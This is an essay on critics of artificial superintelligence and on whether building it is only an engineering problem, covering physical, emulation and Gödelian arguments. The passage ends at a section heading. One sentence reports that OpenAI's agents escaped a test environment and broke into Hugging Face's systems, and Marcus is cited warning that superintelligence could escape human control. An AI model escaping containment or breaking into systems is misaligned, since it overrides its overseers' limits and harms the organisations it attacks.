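# Critics who reject artificial superintelligence, and whether building it is only an engineering problem

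## What superintelligence means and what its critics deny

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014). Philosophers, scientists and the engineers who build today's AI systems disagree on whether such a machine could exist and whether anyone could build one. Some critics hold that machines will never match the best human minds. Others hold that the word describes nothing that could exist. People often reply to both groups that no law of physics rules out superintelligence, so building it is only an engineering problem.

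The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines can think, and some fifteen years later the British statistician I. J. Good asked what would follow if they thought better than people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; most writers date it to 1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The usual name for the process today is recursive self-improvement.

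Good's definition and his prediction can be judged separately. In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, the fiction writer and essayist Ted Chiang disputes the prediction. He asks what it would look like for people to raise their own intelligence in the way Good predicted machines would. He uses IQ as the measure because believers in an intelligence explosion assume that a single number captures intelligence. A reader persuaded by Chiang may still think that people could build a superintelligence by slower means.

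Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard than superintelligence. It means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do, though definitions vary considerably. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, apply the term to any AI that could equal or exceed human intelligence, so their definition of AGI includes superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, expects an AGI to do at least as well as the best human. Definitions of superintelligence also vary. According to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed measuring it against large organisations of people, a standard that many human-level programs working together might meet. Some disputes over whether AGI is near, or already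 here, are partly about which of these standards to use.

The systems in dispute are computer programs, which are lists of exact instructions that a machine carries out step by step. In an ordinary program a person writes the rules for the task, but in a neural network the programmer writes only a general recipe. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function and sends the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the program's output with the desired output and shifting each weight slightly to reduce the error, a vast number of times. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means improving such a model by using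 more computing power, data and parameters (another word for the weights).

An LLM's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, as Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter explain in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). An AI "agent" is an LLM that another program runs in a loop, giving it the goal again at each step.

### Four denials

Public debate conflates at least four objections to superintelligence: that it is impossible in principle, that the idea is incoherent, that it is possible but not achievable in practice, and that present methods will not produce it.

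Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, say that artificial superintelligence is impossible in principle. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that mathematics cannot model such systems in a form that would run on a computer. They conclude that AGI is "for mathematical reasons impossible", and they keep this core argument in the revised second edition of their book (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). If no machine can equal human intelligence, none can greatly exceed it across the board. But the argument also needs the premise that a machine could be intelligent only by running a mathematical model of such a system.

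Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that an imperfect model might be enough, and that a perfect one could even be unhelpful. Landgrebe and Smith's book claims that the task is impossible in principle, but he argues that they show only that it is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques and do not rule out other kinds of theories.

Riemer and Peter argue that the idea of machines "surpassing" human intelligence is incoherent. On their account, human intelligence is inseparable from being a living body with needs and wants, which learns by acting in the world and getting feedback through its senses. An LLM has no body, needs or stake in anything. They infer that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the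 biologist Jennifer Rodger make a related objection in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026). They argue that comparing AI with an individual's intelligence leaves out something essential about human intelligence.

Riemer and Peter accept comparisons on particular tasks. They write that an LLM outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code but fails at things any child can do. Bostrom's definition requires only such comparisons across virtually all domains, so the lack of a single scale of intelligence may not undermine it. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of.

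Some critics accept that superintelligence is a coherent idea and physically possible, but argue that it is out of practical reach. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a December 2025 blog post that computation is a physical process, that hardware is running out of cheap improvements, and that each further step in capability costs far more than the one before. His argument depends on engineering and economic facts that can change within a few years, whereas Landgrebe and Smith base theirs on mathematics, which should not change.

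Yann LeCun, who made his name with early work on neural networks and formerly led AI research at Meta, does not believe that scaling LLMs will lead to AGI or superintelligence. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) reports that he has said so since the first days of ChatGPT. He also doubts that superintelligence is near. When he was asked at a summit in India in February 2026 whether it would arrive soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). He was presumably speaking of his lifetime, which leaves open that somebody will build it later.

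If a company used some method other than scaling LLMs to build a machine that outdid people in almost every field, it would affect these critics' claims differently. Landgrebe, Smith and Dettmers would be wrong, and LeCun would be right. Riemer and Peter could still say that the machine was merely better at a very long list of tasks, but it might then be unclear what their objection rules out.

None of the four objections is the same as the claim that AI poses no risk of human extinction. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, shows the difference. Yascha Mounk introduced him in a 2026 interview as someone who has argued that something like AGI may already exist, yet Kaplan considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. He regards AI systems as products that can do a lot of damage when companies test them badly. In July 2026, OpenAI's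 agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Kaplan blamed the people who had designed the test, citing incompetence and negligence.

A critic can doubt that superintelligence is near and still worry about it. Marcus thinks it most likely will not arrive this decade, but he warns that when it does, it could escape human control unless work on safety gets much better. Landgrebe and Smith think AGI is impossible and find that reassuring, as the subtitle of their book, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, suggests. Even if they are right about AGI, its impossibility rules out only the dangers that require a machine with at least human ability.

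The critics come from several fields and do not belong to a single school of thought. They include philosophers such as Smith, as well as mathematicians and physicists. Roger Penrose, the best known of these, holds that human understanding involves something no program can do. Marcus and Pinker come from cognitive science. LeCun and Dettmers are AI researchers who build the kind of system they are sceptical about, and Chiang writes as an essayist. Their premises often conflict. For example, LeCun now chairs a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, whose work would make little sense if Landgrebe and Smith were right.

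### Three meanings of "only an engineering problem"

People who answer the critics by saying that only engineering remains may mean any of three things.

- The possibility claim: no law of physics or logic forbids a machine that matches or exceeds human intelligence.
- The complete-science claim: no further scientific discovery is needed to build such a machine.
- The known-method claim: present methods, given more computing power, data and refinement, will suffice.

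Each claim on the list is stronger than the one before it. If present methods suffice, no discovery is missing, and if no discovery is missing, nothing in physics or logic forbids the machine. The reverse does not follow. A proof that physics permits a thinking machine would not show that anyone knows enough to build one. The Sun, for example, was proof that nuclear fusion was possible long before any physicist could explain it. People in this debate often talk past each other because they confuse these claims. A defender establishes the possibility claim and assumes that the known-method claim follows, or a critic finds a fault in LLMs and concludes that machines will never think.

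LeCun accepts the possibility claim and rejects the other two. He is trying to build machines more intelligent than today's, which he would be unlikely to attempt if he thought they were physically impossible. He rejects the known-method claim outright. The Decoder (2026) reports that he works on technology beyond the Transformer, the network design behind current LLMs, and that he has argued that child-like learning requires something other than LLMs. He considers such learning a precursor of true intelligence, and nobody has yet shown how to give it to a machine, so he cannot accept the complete-science claim either.

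It is often hard to tell whether AI is missing a discovery or only a refinement. Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, observes that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience while in use. He says working with one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". His remark leaves open whether a modest change to existing training methods would fix this, in which case the claim that the science is complete survives, or whether the fix requires a new idea about how learning works, which would make the claim false.

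Dettmers's position fits awkwardly with this scheme because the known-method claim is conditional on more computing power and data. Someone who believes that the extra computing power will never be affordable can accept that present methods would work with it and still expect no superintelligence.

### The singularity statements of 2026

By the summer of 2026, several heads of AI companies were speaking as though the question of superintelligence had been settled. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". On a podcast of 25 July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk repeated the claim, which he had been making since January. Jensen Huang of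 the chip maker Nvidia disagreed, calling such talk "made up".

Marcus answered that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had said what they meant by "singularity." The word has several meanings. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it in 1993 for the point when machines become more intelligent than humans and begin improving themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who made the term popular in 2005, expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts the unmistakable break Kurzweil described with Altman's version, a gradual change during which people stay in control and daily life seems normal. Under Altman's definition, almost any new capability can count as a sign that the singularity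 has begun, so his statement is hard to refute and, for the same reason, uninformative.

Riemer and Peter say that current systems are not superintelligent in Vinge's sense, partly because an LLM never edits its own weights. But Good's explosion requires machines that design better successors, and a model with fixed weights could do that. Anthropic says that its Claude models already help to build more powerful AI. A better reason for doubt is that humans still direct the work. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure, and the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement. As a test of ability, Marcus listed ten things that an AGI as good as the best human should be able to do, and by his count current AI could do no more than two.

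The argument resumed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checking programs, which found every step valid. Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote "Superintelligence is arriving" in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI, because a gifted mathematician had guided the work for months.

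El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports LeCun's retort to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest, so a triumph in mathematics is not enough to meet it. Whether failing at driving would rule a system out depends on whether driving counts as cognitive performance and on how many exceptions "virtually all" allows.

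## The argument from physics that a machine could match a human mind

People who think that a machine could match a human mind usually start from the fact that the brain consists of ordinary matter. Their argument requires no knowledge of how the brain works:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. A universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, can simulate any physical system.
3. So a computer with the right program could do whatever a brain does.
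4. Nothing in physics marks the human level as a ceiling, so a machine could also do more.

If the premises are true, they show that a machine could match a human mind, but not that anyone knows the right program. *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, a popular version of the argument in *Skeptic*, says that the human brain "isn't magic" and that people could eventually build machines with all its abilities. But it also says that it is unclear how, or how many pieces of the puzzle are missing.

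Early statements of the idea were bolder. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered whether a digital computer could converse well enough to pass for a person. He expected engineers to provide enough storage by the end of the century, and wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming". He estimated that sixty programmers might finish the work in fifty years if none of it had to be discarded. He thought it might be quicker to build a machine with the mind of a child and teach it.

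Five years later John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in a proposal that gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. They planned to work from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This conjecture does not follow from physics alone, because a brain could obey physical laws in every detail without anyone ever managing to describe its abilities precisely.

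In a 2014 newspaper article, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that no physical law stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than the ones in human brains. This is more cautious than Turing's remark about programming, because they claimed only that such arrangements are possible.

### From the Church-Turing thesis to Deutsch's principle

The most contestable premise, that a universal computer can simulate any physical system, grew out of a claim about mathematics. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently proposed precise definitions of computing by a step-by-step procedure. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. He showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of the other's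 rules. According to the Church-Turing thesis, this machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure with unlimited time and paper.

Nobody can prove the thesis in the ordinary way, because it equates an informal notion, "procedure", with a formal one. Turing found his arguments for it "rather unsatisfactory mathematically", as the computer scientist Michael Nielsen recounts in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* (2015). The thesis is only about what counts as a procedure, not about brains or weather, so no discovery in physics would refute it.

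David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, restated the Church-Turing thesis as a claim about nature, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. "Finite means" requires that only a finite part of the machine changes at each step, under a rule that someone could write down. "Perfectly" means that, with some program, no experiment could distinguish the computer from the system, because matching preparations and measurements would give results with the same probabilities.

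Turing's machine does not satisfy the principle if classical physics is true. The state of a classical system, such as the position of a ball, varies continuously, so it has more possible values than there are finite inputs to give the machine. The machine can simulate the ball ever more closely but never perfectly. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew about the forces of nature, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. Such a computer would be faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer could imitate it, very slowly, so it computes no function that Turing's machine cannot.

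The principle is a conjecture about nature because the laws of physics could have been different. Even a calculator can add only because those laws happen to allow it. Logic permits a device that answers questions no Turing machine can answer, such as whether any given program will eventually stop. Deutsch points out that experiments could test a theory that predicted such a device. If the device indicated that a program would run forever, and the program then stopped on an ordinary computer, the theory would be wrong. He compares his principle to the conservation of energy, which no single observation can contradict. Physicists would give up either principle if a theory that violated it passed its crucial tests.

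Deutsch has since claimed to have proved the principle in the 1980s. In a passage that appears in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he says that the universality of computation "remained a guess" until then. But his 1985 paper argued only that the principle is compatible with quantum theory and with the known interactions in nature. Thirty years later, Nielsen wrote that nobody had yet deduced a revised version of the principle from the laws of physics. The revised version requires efficient but only approximate simulation. Physicists still lacked a theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, so it was unclear whether a computer could simulate the evaporation of a black hole. John Preskill and his collaborators had shown how quantum computers could efficiently simulate several simple quantum field theories, but not yet the full Standard Model of particle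 physics.

These gaps may not matter much for the brain. An unsolved problem about black holes affects the argument only if thinking depends on the missing physics, as Penrose believes it does. The claim that a machine could match a human mind may not need Deutsch's principle either. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about Deutsch, argues more simply that if the brain can think, it seems natural that a machine could. Brains show that physics permits matter to think. Something like Deutsch's principle is needed only for the further claim that a digital computer could think too.

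### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) went beyond possibility and argued that superintelligence will arrive within centuries, "absent defeaters". By superintelligence he meant a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a general loss of interest and an effective ban.

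Chalmers kept the definition of a defeater narrow on purpose. If it covered anything that prevents superintelligence, his conclusion would be nearly trivial. A discovery that no machine could reproduce what neurons do, for example, would not count as a defeater. It would show that people never had the capacity, so one of his premises would be false. A lack of resources is harder to classify. Chalmers says that one could treat it either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there.

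Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI relies on emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would be a human-level AI. He concludes that there will be human-level AI unless something prevents it. To support the second premise, he assumes that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, which is close to Deutsch's principle. He also cites the steady growth in what scientists understand and can simulate.

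Penrose and the philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus deny that a program can capture human thought. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require the machine to be a computer. Penrose accepts that the brain works by physical processes, so engineers might build a device that exploits the same ones. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation could behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He finds it harder to rule out that something nonphysical, which nobody could copy, influences the brain. He sees little evidence for this, but does not consider the matter settled.

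Even if physics allows a brain to be emulated, that doesn't tell us when it could be done. Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers, in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, expected good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's relevant structure and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

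Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight, so, according to the evolutionary argument, people who can plan should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve on very few planets, and that anyone who asks about the odds necessarily lives on one of them. Our existence would then be weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce. Intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, which is some evidence that it is not so hard. Chalmers takes the argument seriously, but gives it a secondary role behind emulation because of the worries about luck and complexity.

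Luck weakens the forecast more than it weakens the possibility claim. However improbable human evolution was, it happened, so it must be physically possible.

### Why the human level might not be a ceiling

Neither argument yet shows that a machine could exceed human intelligence. Chalmers concedes that emulation alone does not clearly lead beyond the human level, since past a certain point a better emulation is just a more faithful copy. To get further, he relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve once they work. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, but machine learning probably is, because engineers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

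Chalmers then adopts Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if returns diminish. In one of his examples, a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

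The premise that intelligence can exceed the human level has independent support. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of possible intelligence. The author in Skeptic mentions that human brains were constrained by the size of the birth canal and the need to conserve calories. A digital brain would face different constraints and could be far larger and faster, so a ceiling at exactly the human level would seem an odd coincidence. This does not show how much extra size would increase intelligence, and Chalmers himself does not count greater speed as greater intelligence.

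According to Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, Deutsch holds that there can be only one type of person, the "universal explainer", and that only memory and processing speed limit what such a mind can do. If he is right, a machine could still outdo people at almost everything, which may be enough to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but it could not have ideas that people could never understand.

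Bostrom wrote in 2009 that superintelligence would probably turn out to be technologically feasible, but that nobody could guarantee this a priori. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts his view and lists whether non-biological intelligence is possible among the questions on which experts disagree for reasons other than technical knowledge.

### Landgrebe and Smith's objections

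In October 2026 the two best-known defenders of the view that AGI is mathematically impossible replied to the argument from physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, first restate it in the terms of quantum mechanics. A closed physical system changes over time according to the operator

$$U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}$$

Here *t* is time, *ħ* is a constant of nature and *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions in the system. Applying *U(t)* to the system's starting state gives its state at time *t*. If the brain is a finite physical system that obeys this law, and Deutsch's principle is true, then a universal quantum computer can simulate the brain.

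Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical and describe their position as a version of strict materialism. They object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that modern physics provides only very incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. They are right that the principle is unproven, but it may still be true, and doubting it does not show that AGI is impossible. The existence of brains also supports the claim that AGI is possible, whether or not every other physical system is computable.

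They also object that the simulation needs information nobody can get. Someone would have to specify the Hamiltonian and the initial quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, as well as the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This objection seems decisive against making an exact copy of a particular brain. Measurement cannot in general reveal a system's quantum state, as Deutsch noted in 1985, so no scanner could read the complete state of a living brain.

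The claim that a machine could match a human mind, however, requires only a system with the same abilities. A pocket calculator does arithmetic without simulating an accountant's neurons. No two people have brains in the same quantum state, and a person's brain exchanges atoms with its surroundings every day while the person still speaks the same language. The abilities must therefore depend on something much coarser than the exact state of every particle. Producing an intelligent brain also doesn't require knowing the equations, since parents do it without them. Nor does the environment have to be simulated, since a robot could act in the real one.

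Landgrebe and Smith could answer that we cannot obtain even a coarse model. They accept that partial models of complex systems, such as LLMs, exist and run well on computers, but they deny that anyone can obtain a model of the brain's total behaviour. They argue that human behaviour is a non-ergodic process, one in which past data can mislead about the future, so a machine cannot learn it from examples. The argument from physics does not address this claim about learning and mathematical modelling.

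Landgrebe and Smith concede this when they write that the possibility of simulation in principle is compatible with "the in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". That is hard to reconcile with their claim that AGI is impossible. A practical obstacle might last forever, but it is not a law of physics or logic, so it does not refute the claim that simulation is possible in principle.

Landgrebe and Smith's remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one of the many histories that a non-ergodic system could follow. This would be true of a recording, but Deutsch defined simulation more strictly. His simulated brain must respond as the real one would to any input, including situations that the real one never met. Real brains can't reliably predict the open world either. Landgrebe and Smith define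 intelligence as responding adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and a simulation that responded as the brain does would meet that definition.

### Deutsch on what physics leaves out

Deutsch accepts the argument from physics but denies that only engineering remains. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for Aeon magazine that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he writes that AGI "must be possible" because a program on a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can emulate in any desired detail everything that the laws of physics require objects to do. He adds that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

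Deutsch thinks the missing piece is a philosophical discovery about creativity, without which neither computer science nor neurophysiology will solve the problem. He argues that people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations, which nobody knows how to program. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people make guesses and then look for errors in them. Deutsch thinks that a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas rests on a false theory of knowledge, and he compares building one to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours.

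The LessWrong post that quotes him, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, disputes his claim that there has been no progress and gives probabilistic graphical models, a family of statistical methods, as a counterexample. Events since 2012 challenge his view further. Developers have trained LLMs on recorded text and then on rewards, roughly the approach he ridiculed, and the models now do a wide range of intellectual work. Deutsch's answer is that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI", which makes his position harder to test. The quotation comes from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk he gave in Cambridge, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, which also says that AGI is inevitable but not imminent.

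Chalmers held a milder version of this view in 2010. He thought the main bottleneck was software, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He gave better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Deutsch suspects that the missing discovery is compact. He argues that because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He finds it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. The inference may be too quick, because those genes act on an ape brain that already sees, remembers and learns, and a programmer might have to supply those abilities too. But if he is right that an idea is missing, a machine could match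 a human mind and the science needed to build one is still incomplete.

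## Arguments that the mind does something no program can do

According to the argument from physics, a computer with the right program could do whatever a brain does. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose deny this, arguing from a theorem in logic that mathematicians can see truths that no program can reach. John Searle accepts that a program might behave exactly as a person does, but denies that it would understand anything. Critics of AI often cite these arguments together, although only Lucas and Penrose claim there is a limit on what programs can do.

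### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

Mathematicians prove statements by deriving them from axioms, which they accept without proof. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could check every step of a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, under the ordinary rules of logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, including 0 = 1.

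In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so statements about proofs, such as "formula 57 has no proof", became statements about numbers, which the system can express. He then used the code to construct a sentence, G, that means in effect "G has no proof in this system".

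Suppose the system could prove G. A computer can check a proof, so the system could also prove that this proof exists. But G means that no such proof exists, so the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G. This is what G means, so G is true.

Adding G to the axioms does not solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a new sentence of the same kind. Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent system of this sort cannot prove its own consistency. The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that even a basic system of arithmetic can prove that if a system is consistent, then its G is true. But a consistent system cannot prove its own G, because it cannot prove that it is consistent.

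### Lucas's argument

Lucas, who taught at Oxford, believed that Gödel had refuted the view that minds are machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation, so the statements it can produce as true correspond to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, there is a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
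3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent moves first. The opponent describes a particular machine, and Lucas points to its Gödel sentence, G. The opponent may then add G to the machine, or even a rule that generates such sentences endlessly, but each change produces a different machine with its own G. Lucas argued that adding randomness would not help either, because a machine that reasons properly can choose at random only among valid steps.

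Turing had discussed an objection of this kind in 1950. He replied that people make mistakes too, and that anyone who catches out one machine has scored only a "petty triumph", since another machine could answer the question that defeated the first. Lucas answered that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior. If a mind can do one thing that a given machine cannot, the machine is not an adequate model of the mind, "however trivial the matter is". Lucas is right about the logic, but he still has to show that the mind can do what the machine cannot.

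### Knowing that the system is consistent

Gödel's proof shows that G is true if the system is consistent. A machine can prove that conditional as well as a person can. Lucas's mathematician has an advantage only if he also knows that the system is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that simple arithmetic is consistent. But a formal system that captured all of someone's mathematical reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it contained a contradiction.

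The Harvard philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, accuses Lucas of confusing two statements. The first is the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent. The second is the enormously complex mathematical statement that would result from applying Gödel's theorem to a complete formal description of those methods. A mathematician could believe the first and not recognise the second if she saw it.

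Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency. In the late nineteenth century, Gottlob Frege built a formal theory of sets on principles that seemed obvious, and Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction in it. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own G, so its G is false. A logician who had applied Lucas's reasoning to Frege's system would have wrongly concluded that its G was true.

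Lucas knew that his argument depended on consistency, and he spent much of his paper defending that assumption. He thought people could reasonably claim to know that they are consistent, apart from their mistakes. An inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people won't assert just anything, and they withdraw contradictions once they notice them. He added that thought is possible only if we assume our own consistency. These are good reasons to hope that human reasoning is consistent underneath, but the argument requires knowing that a particular formal system is consistent, and they don't establish that.

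Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that human contradictions resemble occasional malfunctions, and that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. Putnam disputed this in 1995. He wrote that a program simulating mathematicians who sometimes change their minds would have to be able to change its mind too, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. He seems to be right about the theorem in its usual form, which concerns systems whose theorems a program could list one by one. If a program can withdraw its earlier claims, there may be no way to list the ones it will never withdraw.

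### Penrose's first argument

Penrose defended a more careful version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He used Turing's form of Gödel's theorem, which concerns programs that never stop. He numbered all the programs that take a whole number as input and wrote $C_q(n)$ for program *q* running on input *n*. He then let *A* be a reliable procedure for showing that computations never stop. Given *q* and *n*, *A* halts only if $C_q(n)$ runs forever.

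Now give *A* the same number twice. The computation $A(n,n)$ depends on a single number, so it must appear somewhere in the list of programs, say as number *k*:

$$A(n,n) = C_k(n)$$

When *n* = *k*, $A(k,k)$ and $C_k(k)$ are the same computation. If it halted, *A* would have falsely indicated that $C_k(k)$ never halts. Since *A* is reliable, the computation must run forever. Anyone who knows that *A* is reliable can therefore see that $C_k(k)$ never halts, although *A* can never establish it.

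Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by using "a knowably sound algorithm". An algorithm is sound if it never yields a falsehood. If mathematicians used such an algorithm and knew it was sound, they could see a truth that it could not yield. Feferman found several technical errors in Penrose's treatment of the logic but thought correcting them would not affect the argument. Penrose (1996) accepted the corrections in a reply to nine reviewers.

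Several of Penrose's critics also accept this conclusion, because it still allows for people to run on a sound program without being able to know that it is sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, says we should expect this if the mind is a program. He grants that human mathematical ability is sound underneath, despite the errors people make. In his view, we could not tell by introspection which program we are. A scientist might discover it by studying brains, but she would be using information from outside the program, which Gödel's theorem does not forbid.

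Penrose therefore needs to show that if our heads ran a sound program, we could recognise it as sound. He argues that such a program would amount to a set of axioms and rules. Mathematicians would see that the axioms were true and would hardly rely on rules they found "fundamentally dubious".

Putnam asks us to imagine the program as a volume of code the size of the New York telephone book. We could write it down and still have no idea whether it produced only correct proofs. He says Penrose overlooks such programs and considers only those simple enough to understand and those too long to write down. Chalmers adds that a simulation of a whole brain would not look like a neat logical system. We can convert any program that outputs theorems into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original program. He gives neural networks as an example of programs that don't break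 down into axioms and rules of inference. This description fits today's large language models, which are far larger than any network of 1995.

Penrose agrees that a sound but unrecognisable program is logically possible. He finds it far-fetched, partly because evolution would have had to produce a program that could handle mathematics far subtler than anything that affected whether our ancestors survived. He thinks natural selection more plausibly favoured a general quality of "understanding", which he takes to be non-computational. But natural selection could equally have favoured a general ability to reason that a program could reproduce. Using an old ability for a new purpose does not show whether that ability is computable.

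He also denies that human error undermines his argument. Mathematicians can correct their errors, he says, so they must be able to perceive an ideal standard, and he asks how they could approach a non-computable ideal if they were only computers. Putnam objects that this confuses the program of an actual mathematician's brain with the program of a hypothetical ideal mathematician. Computers can also approach ideals that they cannot reach. For example, software already determines whether many programs will stop, although no program can do so in every case.

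### Penrose's second argument

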